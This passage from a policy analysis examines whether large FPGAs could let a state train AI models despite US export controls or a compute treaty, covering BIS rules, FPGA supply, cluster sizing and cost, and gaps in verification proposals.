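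The rule applies to logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. When a factory or a packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The presumption binds only factories and packaging companies, and the rule originally gave them three ways to overcome it:

- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can vouch for the chip's TPP and performance density.
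- The factory can package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirm that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list can confirm the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

BIS chose transistor count because the factory can determine it without knowing how the chip works. The factory multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million, so a die would need about 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit of 30 billion, which is more than a single die can normally cover. A 7-nanometre process fits about 95 million, so a die reaches the limit at about 315 square millimetres. If the estimated count is too high,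 the factory can use design software to count the transistors in the layout.

Transistor counts are an especially poor guide to the AI performance of FPGAs. Xilinx's VU19P, a very large FPGA for testing chip designs, contains 35 billion transistors, nearly half as many as an H100. But its 3,840 DSP blocks give it a TPP of less than 200, compared with 15,824 for the H100. Most of an FPGA's transistors go into its lookup tables, configuration memory and programmable wiring. The transistor test causes few problems for AMD, which owns Xilinx, because AMD is an approved designer and can vouch for its own chips. A Chinese designer of an equally large FPGA would fail the test even though its chip was far below the AI thresholds.

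Smaller Chinese FPGAs could still pass until November 2026, when BIS closed both transistor routes to many designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains that the change applies to designers that are based in China, Russia and other countries of concern or have a parent company there, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and dividing AI chips into parts small enough to pass the transistor test. Small design firms without approved status had been the main users of this route. The 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved worldwide, six of them South Korean, now stand to lose some business.

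The firms affected can use only the route through an approved or authorised designer, which is very narrow for Chinese firms. An authorised designer can't be based in China or have its ultimate parent there, so a Chinese company would need individual approval from BIS. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers in eligible countries until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, but didn't make Chinese firms eligible for authorised status.

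As a result, if a Chinese company designs a modest 16-nanometre FPGA for phone masts and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, BIS now presumes that the chip is an AI accelerator. The foundry would need a licence to send the chips to China, which BIS would refuse by default. The designer can avoid this by using an older process with planar transistors, such as 28-nanometre, but it then gets fewer multipliers in the same area and usually a slower clock. It can also look for a factory in China. The rule therefore hinders China's future FPGAs more than it controls the American ones already in use there.

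### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company can train on chips without importing them by renting them in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. US rules therefore didn't stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting accelerators to Chinese customers who couldn't import them.

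BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced AI chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

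The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so about 758 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would complete 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for a single training run, in about 39 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network, so splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid it.

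Most FPGAs remain outside this control. Morrison Foerster lists the covered hardware as chips under 3A090.a and 3A090.b, computers under the matching entry 4A090, and some related products that contain such chips. The list does not include entry 3A001.a.7. A data centre would need about 43,000 V80s to match the peak 16-bit rate of 758 H100s, but those V80s would add nothing to its aggregate TPP, because the V80 scores too low to fall under the AI entry. A Versal chip that did fall under that entry would count like any other AI chip.

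The clearest gap for FPGAs in the US rules is that BIS leaves out every chip that is too weak on its own when it adds up the performance of a data centre. This makes little sense in principle for a limit on total computing power, because enough weak chips can equal a few strong ones. In practice, the omission saves regulators from counting every FPGA in every network switch, and exploiting it would take a very large number of FPGAs. The foreign data centre would also have to buy them openly, and an order for 43,000 identical FPGA cards would be highly unusual.

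The November rule also extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. It had never enforced that rule. Among FPGAs, the new country list affects only the few hybrids under 3A090.

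### Rules in other countries

The US limits on pins and transceivers come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and goods with military uses. Singapore is not a member, but its 2021 control list has the same limits of 700 connections and 500 gigabits per second. A state that wanted large FPGAs from another supplier country would therefore often face similar limits.

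TPP has no such international basis, and AMD describes the American restrictions on GPUs and related products as unilateral. The United States applies them abroad through its foreign direct product rule, which can require a US licence for a chip made in another country with American technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced computing chips in November 2026. American controls can therefore reach a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea even if allied governments don't adopt their own version of 3A090. But an FPGA that Chinese companies designed and made without American technology would fall outside all the US entries, however many transceivers or multipliers it had.

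## How many large FPGAs exist and who makes them

Most FPGAs are far too small to matter for training. Altera's chief executive, Raghib Hussain, expects each robot to contain $100 to several hundred dollars' worth of FPGAs (Reuters, *Altera returns to growth as AI, robotics fuel demand, CEO says*, 2026), whereas a single Alveo V80 card costs $9,495. The article's photograph shows an even smaller chip, a Cyclone II that Ukraine's military recovered from a Russian guided rocket. The largest Cyclone II has 150 multipliers, so matching one V80's DSP blocks would take dozens of them. The total number of FPGAs is therefore a poor guide to how much training they could do. Here, a large FPGA means one with at least about 1,500 DSP blocks, or a hybrid with a comparable array of AI Engines.

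Two American companies, AMD and Altera, make nearly all large FPGAs. AMD got its FPGAs by buying Xilinx in 2022. Altera belonged to Intel until 2025, when the investment firm Silver Lake bought 51% of it in a deal that valued the company at $8.75 billion. Intel (2025) called Altera the largest company that makes only FPGAs. Achronix, a much smaller business, also sells a large FPGA, while Lattice and Microchip mostly sell smaller chips. AMD has its large FPGAs made at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, and Altera uses both TSMC and Intel's factories. To learn how many large FPGAs enter the market each year, a government would need records from only a handful of companies.

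### An estimate of yearly sales

Neither AMD nor Altera publishes the number of chips it sells, but revenue gives a rough estimate:

large FPGAs per year = FPGA revenue × share of revenue from large chips / average price

AMD reports most of its FPGA sales in its Embedded segment, which had revenue of $950 million in the last quarter of 2025 (AMD, 2026). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $870 million, based on the 6% growth reported in *Altera’s Growth Signals a Recovery in the FPGA Market* (Schwiger, 2026). It was $977 million in the second quarter, according to AMD's results for that quarter, and $1,109 million in the third, according to *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The four quarters total about $3.9 billion.

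Some of that revenue comes from ordinary embedded processors, and AMD does not say how much. But the figure leaves out FPGAs for data centres, which AMD counts in its Data Center segment, where server processors and GPUs bring in far more revenue.

Altera no longer publishes its revenue. Intel reported Altera's 2024 revenue as $1.5 billion, and Hussain told Reuters that Altera grew by more than 20% in 2025 and expects growth in the mid-20s percent in 2026. At those rates, revenue would be about $1.8 billion for 2025 and $2.25 billion for 2026.

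The remaining two inputs are guesses. Large chips might bring in a fifth to half of FPGA revenue. Prices are just as uncertain, because distributors often list single large chips at over $10,000, but bulk buyers pay far less.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AMD's Embedded revenue from FPGAs and hybrids | 75% | 95% |
| AMD's FPGA revenue | $2.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
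| Altera's revenue | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Share of both from large chips | 20% | 50% |
| Revenue from large chips | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Average price | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Large FPGAs sold per year | about 200,000 | about 3 million |

Each column combines assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction, so the true number is probably well inside the range. A 35% share and a $2,500 price give about 800,000 a year.

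Matching the peak speed of 758 H100s would take 43,000 V80 cards, or about a fifth of the yearly supply of large FPGAs on the low estimate and 1.4% on the high one. Even 1.4% is a lot for one unknown customer to order. These shares count every large FPGA equally, although many are much slower than the V80 and most have no HBM.

Sales are rising again after a slump. Altera's revenue was $2.9 billion in 2023, before customers ran down their inventories and moved their spending to GPUs. But the growth does not come from training. According to Schwiger, Hussain thinks FPGAs no longer compete with GPUs for training or large-scale inference, and belong beside them, handling connections and preparing data. KSL's *Silver Lake, Intel-backed Altera confidentially files for US IPO* reports that Altera filed confidentially for a US stock-market listing in September 2026. A listing would require the company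 to publish its revenue again, which would remove the need for one of the guesses.

AMD has launched a version of its Versal Premium chips with memory in the same package, for test equipment, professional video, communications and defence. Until recently, FPGAs for these markets mostly relied on memory elsewhere on the board. If more of them come with fast memory, chips bought for ordinary purposes will be easier to reuse for training, which could matter more than the growth in sales.

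### Where the chips are now

If large FPGAs stay in use for about eight years, and yearly sales have stayed near today's level, between 1.6 million and 24 million are in service. The largest known fleet suggests the low end is too low. Microsoft engineers reported in 2018 that the company had put FPGAs in every new server for its Azure cloud since late 2015, in a fleet of more than a million servers. If that meant about a million FPGAs, Microsoft was installing roughly 400,000 a year. At $5,000 each, they would have cost $2 billion a year, about as much as Intel's entire FPGA revenue at the time, so Microsoft must have paid far less.

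The table gives an example of a chip or card from each of the main civilian uses.

| Use | Example | DSP blocks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's servers | Stratix V D5 | 1,590 | 4 GB on the board |
| Amazon's rental servers | Virtex VU47P | 9,024 | 16 GB HBM, plus modules |
| Testing chip designs | Virtex VU19P | 3,840 | optional modules |
| Mobile base stations | Zynq RFSoC | up to 4,272 | on the board |
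| Financial trading | Alveo UL3524 | 1,680 | on the board |

Microsoft's FPGAs would be the easiest to reuse in place. Each sits between a server and the network and handles network traffic, but Microsoft designed the system so that FPGAs in different servers could also work together on other jobs. The early ones are weak, though. Each of the 1,590 DSP blocks in a Stratix V chip can do two 18-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations and assuming a 400 MHz clock, one chip peaks at 2.5 trillion operations per second, so a million of them would equal about 2,600 H100s at peak. Each chip's 4 GB of memory would hold the training state of only 250 million parameters, and a circuit for training would have to share the FPGA with the network functions. The fleet also belongs to an American company with plenty of GPUs, so it is of little use to a state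 under US export controls. It would matter more under a compute agreement that also bound the United States.

Hobbyists have bought retired boards from this fleet on the second-hand market. A patient buyer could collect FPGAs this way without dealing with the manufacturer, but the boards would be old and of several kinds.

Amazon rents out FPGAs by the hour. Its F2 servers hold up to eight VU47P chips, which makes them some of the best-equipped FPGA machines for training outside a laboratory. Alibaba has offered servers with the VU9P, the chip used in DarkFPGA. Neither company says how many it has. A state could use Alibaba's chips where they are if the company cooperated. Renting from Amazon would be much riskier for a secret project, because customers submit their designs to Amazon, whose software produces the configuration file. Altera says in a Business Wire statement that its FPGAs are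 also widely deployed in data centres, on accelerator and network cards. Repurposing an FPGA on a network card would disrupt the server's connections.

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell machines full of FPGAs for testing chip designs. These are probably the best candidates for reuse in place, since the FPGAs are already in racks with power, cooling and many direct links between them. The VU19P, an FPGA often used in these machines, is less suitable for training because it has few DSP blocks for its size and engineers have to add memory on separate boards. The machines are expensive and scarce, and a state that took them for training would delay its own chip designers.

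Mobile base stations are numerous, with more than 4 million for 5G in China alone, but most do not contain a large FPGA. Network manufacturers often start with FPGAs and switch to custom chips once a design is stable, as Nokia did when the FPGAs in its early 5G equipment proved too expensive. The remaining FPGAs are on masts and rooftops, in sealed boxes with just enough cooling for radio work. Using them together for training would be difficult because the links between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre and also have to carry phone traffic.

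A state could remove the chips instead. Manufacturers solder a large FPGA to its board at two thousand or more points underneath the package. A workshop would have to heat the chip until it came off, replace the solder, and mount it on a new board with suitable memory and power supplies. Chinese workshops have done this with Nvidia gaming GPUs, so it is possible at some scale. But one board design can be reused for every GPU of the same model, while base stations contain many types of FPGA, each needing its own design. Removing each chip would also put part of the phone network out of service.

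Trading firms use FPGAs to react to market prices within nanoseconds. AMD's UL3524 card is built for this, with very fast transceivers and few DSP blocks. The cards sit in ordinary servers and would be easy to remove, but the trading industry is too small to supply many.

Defence is a larger user. Radars and electronic-warfare systems often use large FPGAs to process many signals at once, and armed forces rarely publish how many they have. A government could take spare parts from military stores without making a purchase that outsiders would notice. However, it could then no longer use those parts to repair its radars and missiles, and it would gain fairly little computing power. Removing chips already installed in weapons would be an even greater sacrifice.

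### China's stockpiles and its own manufacturers

The best-known stockpile of American FPGAs belongs to Huawei. Nikkei reported in May 2020 that the company had built up as much as two years' supply of crucial American chips, mainly Intel's server processors and Xilinx's FPGAs, but did not give the number of FPGAs. Xilinx had sales of about $3 billion a year at the time. If Huawei accounted for 7% of that, two years' supply would have been worth $420 million. At the shares and prices used above for yearly sales, that would buy between 17,000 and 210,000 large chips. Huawei wanted them for base stations and cloud servers, so it has probably installed most of them since.

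China also has several FPGA manufacturers of its own. The table lists the largest well-documented device from each of the four main ones.

| Manufacturer | Process | Device | Logic cells | DSP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan Microelectronics | 28 nm | JFM7VX690T | about 690,000 | 3,600 |
| Pango | 28 nm | PG2T390H | about 390,000 | 840 |
| Anlogic | 28 nm | PH1A400 | about 400,000 | – |
| Gowin | 22 nm | GW5AT-138 | about 138,000 | 298 |

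Only Fudan's chip clearly counts as large. It closely resembles a Xilinx FPGA from the early 2010s and has 3,600 blocks that each do one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per cycle. At an assumed 500 MHz, its peak is 3.6 trillion 16-bit integer operations per second. About 275 of these chips would match the peak of one H100.

Fudan, Anlogic, Pango and Gowin don't publish how many large chips they ship. Fudan's sales of FPGAs and related chips came to roughly 1.1 billion yuan in 2024, or about $155 million. If half of that came from large devices at $1,000 to $5,000 each, it sold between 16,000 and 78,000 of them. Even 78,000 would have a lower combined peak speed than 300 H100s. Anlogic's revenue from all its products was about 650 million yuan in the same year, and Pango and Gowin are privately held.

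Fudan has said it is developing much larger FPGAs with non-planar transistors, on a process between 10 and 20 nanometres. Foreign foundries would have trouble making them, because the United States presumes that such chips are AI accelerators. It also added Fudan to its Entity List in September 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company American technology. Fudan's next generation of FPGAs therefore probably depends on advanced production lines in China, which Chinese AI chipmakers also want to use.

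### Why not make accelerators instead?

A factory that can make large FPGAs can also make AI accelerators, which do far more arithmetic per unit of silicon area. TSMC makes both AMD's Versal chips and Nvidia's A100 with its 7-nanometre technology. The A100's peak 16-bit arithmetic speed is about 18 times that of AMD's V80, so if the two chips are about the same size, a wafer of A100s provides about 18 times as much arithmetic capacity as a wafer of V80 chips.

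The same is true of older processes. Google's first TPU used a 28-nanometre process, like Fudan's FPGA. The TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit integers and ran at 700 MHz, so its peak was 65,536 × 2 × 700 MHz, or 92 trillion operations per second. That is about 26 times the speed of Fudan's chip. Google built the TPU only for inference, and training would need wider numbers. But if 16-bit multipliers took four times the area, so the chip had a quarter as many, it would still be more than six times as fast as the FPGA.

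Designing an accelerator takes time and skill, but so does designing a large FPGA and its place-and-route software. China already has many companies that make accelerators, including some that say they can do so on a 14-nanometre process. If training speed were all that mattered, a government with a limited number of advanced wafers would have no reason to use them for FPGAs.

This argument applies only to chips that a state has yet to make. FPGAs that it already owns, or can buy from AMD or Altera through distributors, use none of its wafers. A state with no advanced factory can't make accelerators, so its alternatives to FPGAs are smuggled GPUs or nothing.

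Secrecy is a better reason to manufacture FPGAs. If a compute agreement placed inspectors in every advanced chip factory, a run of accelerators would openly break the rules, but a state could justify a run of FPGAs with orders from phone companies. It could then divert some of the finished chips to a training cluster. Each wafer of FPGAs would provide perhaps an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a wafer of accelerators, but inspectors would stop the accelerators at the factory.

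Inspectors could uncover this plan by comparing the number of FPGAs leaving the factory with the number that phone companies install, especially since each chip is slow and the state would have to divert a great many. The state could divert fewer chips if it added more hard-wired multipliers to each one, as Intel did with the tensor blocks in the Stratix 10 NX. But the multipliers would be visible in the layout, and the chip would look more like the accelerator it was meant to replace. A state with a secret factory would not need the disguise and could make accelerators there instead.

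## What a state's FPGA cluster could train

An FPGA cluster has useful training capacity if it can train a model that matters within a set time. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, so under such an agreement any cluster that can complete a run of that size matters. A state under export controls needs more capacity, because it can already download open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took 4 to 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and it gains little by training a weaker general model from scratch. Matching the leading American developers takes still more operations. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so 10^26 is a reasonable upper target.

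The number of cards a state needs depends on the size of the run, the sustained rate of each card and the time allowed:

cards = operations / (sustained rate per card × time)

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. Suppose each card sustains 20 TFLOPS. The 70-billion-parameter example, at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, then takes

6.3 × 10^24 / (20 × 10^12 × 3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 10,000 card-years,

which could mean 10,000 cards for one year or 5,000 for two. H100s sustaining 400 TFLOPS would need about 500 GPU-years.

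### A realistic speed per card

An Alveo V80 can't reach 20 TFLOPS in 16-bit training because its peak in that format is 17.5. It could reach 20 in 8-bit arithmetic by sustaining 27% of its peak, but nobody has published a training design that fast.

The 4,000-card cluster used earlier to estimate communication times gives a better figure. Its cards ran at 7 TFLOPS while computing, but they also recomputed activations and waited for each other, so a batch of 4 million tokens took about 113 seconds. Not counting the recomputation, training on that batch requires 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^6) = 1.68 × 10^18 operations, so each card averaged 3.7 TFLOPS. At this speed, the cluster would take more than 13 years to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

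The low estimate assumes that a V80 reaches 8% of its 16-bit peak, which would sustain 1.4 TFLOPS. DarkFPGA reached about 8% of its chip's 8-bit peak, sustaining 1.4 trillion operations per second. The high estimate assumes that a V80 reaches 40% of its 8-bit peak, which would sustain 30 trillion operations per second. That is close to the 32 trillion that the Stratix 10 NX reached in its best inference test.

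The table shows how many cards would finish each run in one year. The example models are only illustrations of each size.

| Operations | Example model | V80s at 1.4 TFLOPS | V80s at 4 TFLOPS | V80s at 30 TFLOPS | H100s at 400 TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 7 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 2,300 | 790 | 110 | 8 |
| 10^24 | 20 billion parameters, 8.3 trillion tokens | 23,000 | 7,900 | 1,100 | 79 |
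| 10^25 | 70 billion parameters, 24 trillion tokens | 230,000 | 79,000 | 11,000 | 790 |
| 10^26 | 200 billion parameters, 83 trillion tokens | 2.3 million | 790,000 | 110,000 | 7,900 |

On the middle estimate, one H100 does the work of 100 V80s. A state could plausibly assemble enough cards for a training run of 10^23 operations, and a determined one could probably assemble enough for 10^24. A run of 10^26 would take 790,000 cards, about as many large FPGAs as the world buys in a year.

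Hybrid chips might do better. If AMD's 2VE3858 sustained 40% of its rated FP8 speed, about 430 of them could complete 10^24 operations in a year. But the chip relies on external memory, and its test board has only 20 GB of it, so the AI Engines might spend much of their time waiting for data.

China's own FPGAs are much weaker. Fudan's largest well-documented chip would sustain about 1.4 trillion operations per second at 40% of its peak. A year's output, estimated earlier at 16,000 to 78,000 large chips, could complete between 0.7 and 3.5 × 10^24 operations in a year at that rate. At 8% of peak, even 78,000 chips would complete fewer than 10^24.

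### Cost, power and staff

The next table uses the middle estimate of 4 TFLOPS for a V80, AMD's list price of $9,495, and an assumed price of $30,000 for an H100. Servers, networking and cooling add to the power use of both chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, which is 1.7 times the chip's own draw. At the same ratio, a 190-watt V80 needs about 326 watts.

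| Operations in one year | Price of V80s | Power for V80s | Price of H100s | Power for H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $7.5 million | 0.26 MW | $0.24 million | 0.01 MW |
| 10^24 | $75 million | 2.6 MW | $2.4 million | 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | $750 million | 26 MW | $24 million | 1 MW |
| 10^26 | $7.5 billion | 260 MW | $240 million | 9.5 MW |

The FPGAs cost about 32 times as much as the H100s and use 27 times as much power, but neither difference would stop a wealthy state from attempting 10^24 operations. Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Drawing 2.6 megawatts for a year costs about $2.3 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

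Staff costs depend much less on the number of cards, because the same circuit and software run on all of them. Employing 200 engineers for two years at $200,000 each per year would cost $80 million, slightly more than the cards for 10^24 operations and over ten times as much as the cards for 10^23. The state could reuse their work for later runs, so a programme that trained several models would get better value than one that trained a single small model.

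### The assumptions that matter most

| Assumption | Range | Difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained speed per card | 1.4 to 30 TFLOPS | 21-fold in the number of cards |
| Time allowed | 100 days to 2 years | 7-fold in the number of cards |
| Price per card | $1,000 to $9,495 | 9-fold in cost, none in the number of cards |
| Two years of better training methods | 3-fold to 6-fold gain per year | 9-fold to 36-fold fewer operations for the same capability |

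Sustained speed is the most important hardware assumption. Its 21-fold range combines a fivefold difference in the share of peak speed that a design reaches with a 4.3-fold difference between the V80's 8-bit and 16-bit peaks. Good engineers or AI agents could therefore reduce the number of cards a state needs, which would help it far more than a discount from the distributor. The most valuable experiment would be to train a transformer in 8-bit on a few dozen linked V80s, since it would show whether 30 TFLOPS per card is realistic.

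But better training methods could change the answer even more than the whole range of FPGA speeds, and they need no new chips.

### As training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, for example through better model designs and training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same ones. It estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold per year. Scher and Thiergart cite an earlier estimate of about threefold.

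If the gain is a factor of g per year, a capability that takes C operations to train today will take C / g^t after t years. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 and shows how many V80s, at 4 TFLOPS each, could train an equally capable one in a year.

| Year | Operations at 3-fold gains | V80s | Operations at 6-fold gains | V80s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 790,000 | 10^26 | 790,000 |
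| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 260,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 130,000 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 88,000 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 22,000 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 29,000 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3,700 |

If the compute needed for training falls by a factor of six each year, an FPGA cluster for a run that seems hopeless in 2026 becomes affordable by 2029. The number of H100s needed for the same run also falls, from 7,900 to 37, which would fit in five ordinary GPU servers. FPGAs would therefore be able to train more, but a state would have less need for them, because it would find it much easier to get 37 smuggled GPUs than 3,700 FPGAs and the engineers to program them.

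A small cluster might not get the full gain from better algorithms. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a model design that activates only some of its parameters on each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. An FPGA cluster limited to 10^23 or 10^24 operations would then benefit less than the yearly average suggests. The state also has to learn the new methods, which companies often keep secret, and may have to redesign its circuits to use them.

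Meanwhile, developers with more hardware will use the same methods to train better models. Epoch AI, a research group, projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. A state that reaches the 2026 frontier in 2029 might still be far behind its rivals. But if a compute agreement stopped frontier training, the rivals would stop advancing and the state could catch up.

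This possibility worries some supporters of such agreements. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figures undermine the plan. Plan A lets researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computation than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

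Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. He guesses that one of them took 3 × 10^26 and that matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10^26. If he is right, no realistic FPGA cluster could match that model today, and the concern is about the next few years.

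Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from the company's figures that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. An FPGA cluster would still need about 79,000 V80s to reach 10^25 operations in a year.

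### Fine-tuning and small models

A state with a few hundred FPGAs could do more by starting from somebody else's model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations. At 4 TFLOPS per card, 40 V80s would finish in about a month. Adapting the model to the state's own documents or tasks in this way would take about a ten-thousandth of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1.

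Engineers can reduce the work further by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added to each layer. The chip still runs the forward pass and carries the error signal back through every layer, but it no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights. This cuts the arithmetic from about six operations per parameter per token to four and removes most of the training state. The weights and remaining state fit on little more than the five cards needed to run the finished model, though the cards also need room for activations.

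Small specialised models are an even better fit. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 16 GB of training state, so a single V80 can hold it, and the cards only have to exchange gradients. Training it on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations. If each card sustains 7 TFLOPS because it no longer waits for other stages, 100 cards would finish in about ten days. A military might want such models to classify radar signals or satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

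These jobs are useful to a state, but they are weak evidence that FPGAs can replace accelerators. A handful of H100s, or a larger number of gaming GPUs, could do them with ordinary software. A compute agreement aimed at the most capable models would probably permit most of these jobs.

### Using FPGAs to free GPUs

A state that already has some GPUs may gain more from FPGAs by using them for inference rather than training, which would free GPUs for training. The number of FPGAs needed to free each GPU depends on how many requests a chip processes together, because batching makes better use of a GPU's arithmetic units. The table gives the roofline model's upper limits for 16-bit weights.

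| Requests processed together | V80 limit | H100 limit | V80s to replace one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 TFLOPS | 3.35 TFLOPS | 4 |
| 64 | 17.5 TFLOPS | 214 TFLOPS | 12 |
| 256 | 17.5 TFLOPS | 858 TFLOPS | 49 |

If requests are served one at a time, about 4,100 V80s could take over inference from 1,000 H100s, which could then complete 1.3 × 10^25 training operations in a year. Training directly on the V80s would complete 5 × 10^23, about a 24th as much. Even with 256 requests at a time, freeing GPUs gives about twice as much training as training on the FPGAs. These ratios assume that both chips get equally close to their limits. They leave out the memory that each user's conversation takes up and the cost of adapting the service to FPGAs, though engineers have already built several FPGA designs for language-model inference.

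Reinforcement learning might use FPGAs and GPUs at once. In this form of training, a model writes many attempts at a task, and the developer updates its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so FPGAs could do it while GPUs computed the updates. The GPUs would have to send the FPGAs new weights regularly, 140 GB at a time for a 70-billion-parameter model.

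Using FPGAs to free up GPUs matters most under export controls, because China has many GPUs and wants to use more of them for training. It matters less under a compute agreement with good monitoring, because the freed GPUs would still be in declared data centres, where inspectors could check whether they were being used for a prohibited training run.

The main alternatives to an FPGA cluster are smuggling and renting AI chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One company, Megaspeed, bought at least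 $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent out to Chinese customers. At list price, the same money would buy about 484,000 V80s, with the combined training capacity of only 4,800 H100s. The November 2026 rule on remote access may make renting harder, but FPGAs would become attractive only if smuggling also became much harder.

### What verification proposals count

Most proposals for verifying compute agreements focus on specialised AI chips, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes monitoring specialised machine-learning chips and their supply chain while leaving consumer devices alone, but a large FPGA fits neither category. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty that requires states to report "cutting-edge, AI-specialized chips", which also seems to exclude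 FPGAs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests unique identifiers for "AI-capable chips", a broader term that could include FPGAs.

Later proposals have mostly kept the same focus. Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight of them, including a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues to inspect chip factories, track production and keep a registry of where chips are. Only the draft treaty would control exports of non-AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to pool a lot of consumer hardware. The same reasoning applies to FPGAs, since any large training cluster would need thousands of them.

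Baker and colleagues define a large-scale cluster as one with computing power equal to thousands of high-end AI chips, whatever type of chip it uses. On the middle estimate, it would take about 100,000 V80s to match even 1,000 H100s. A cluster of 7,900 V80s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a year, but it would fall far below this definition. The same is true of 79 H100s, so the gap comes from the treaty's low limit and exists without FPGAs.

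Extending the monitoring methods to FPGAs would be difficult. Shavit wants firmware on each AI chip to save occasional snapshots of the model's weights for inspectors. An FPGA's owner designs the circuit that controls the memory and could leave this function out. The draft treaty would allow limits on the precision of a chip's arithmetic, to separate AI from other work, but an FPGA's owner can build multipliers of any width. Devices outside the chip, such as power meters and network taps, seem more promising. Baker and colleagues say engineers could add some of them to existing hardware, although these methods still have unsolved technical problems.

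The draft treaty also requires operators to switch off AI hardware that inspectors cannot verify. If its definition of AI hardware covered every large FPGA, this rule could shut down phone networks and medical equipment. A workable rule would probably apply only to FPGAs housed in large numbers in one facility, or linked to work as a single system.

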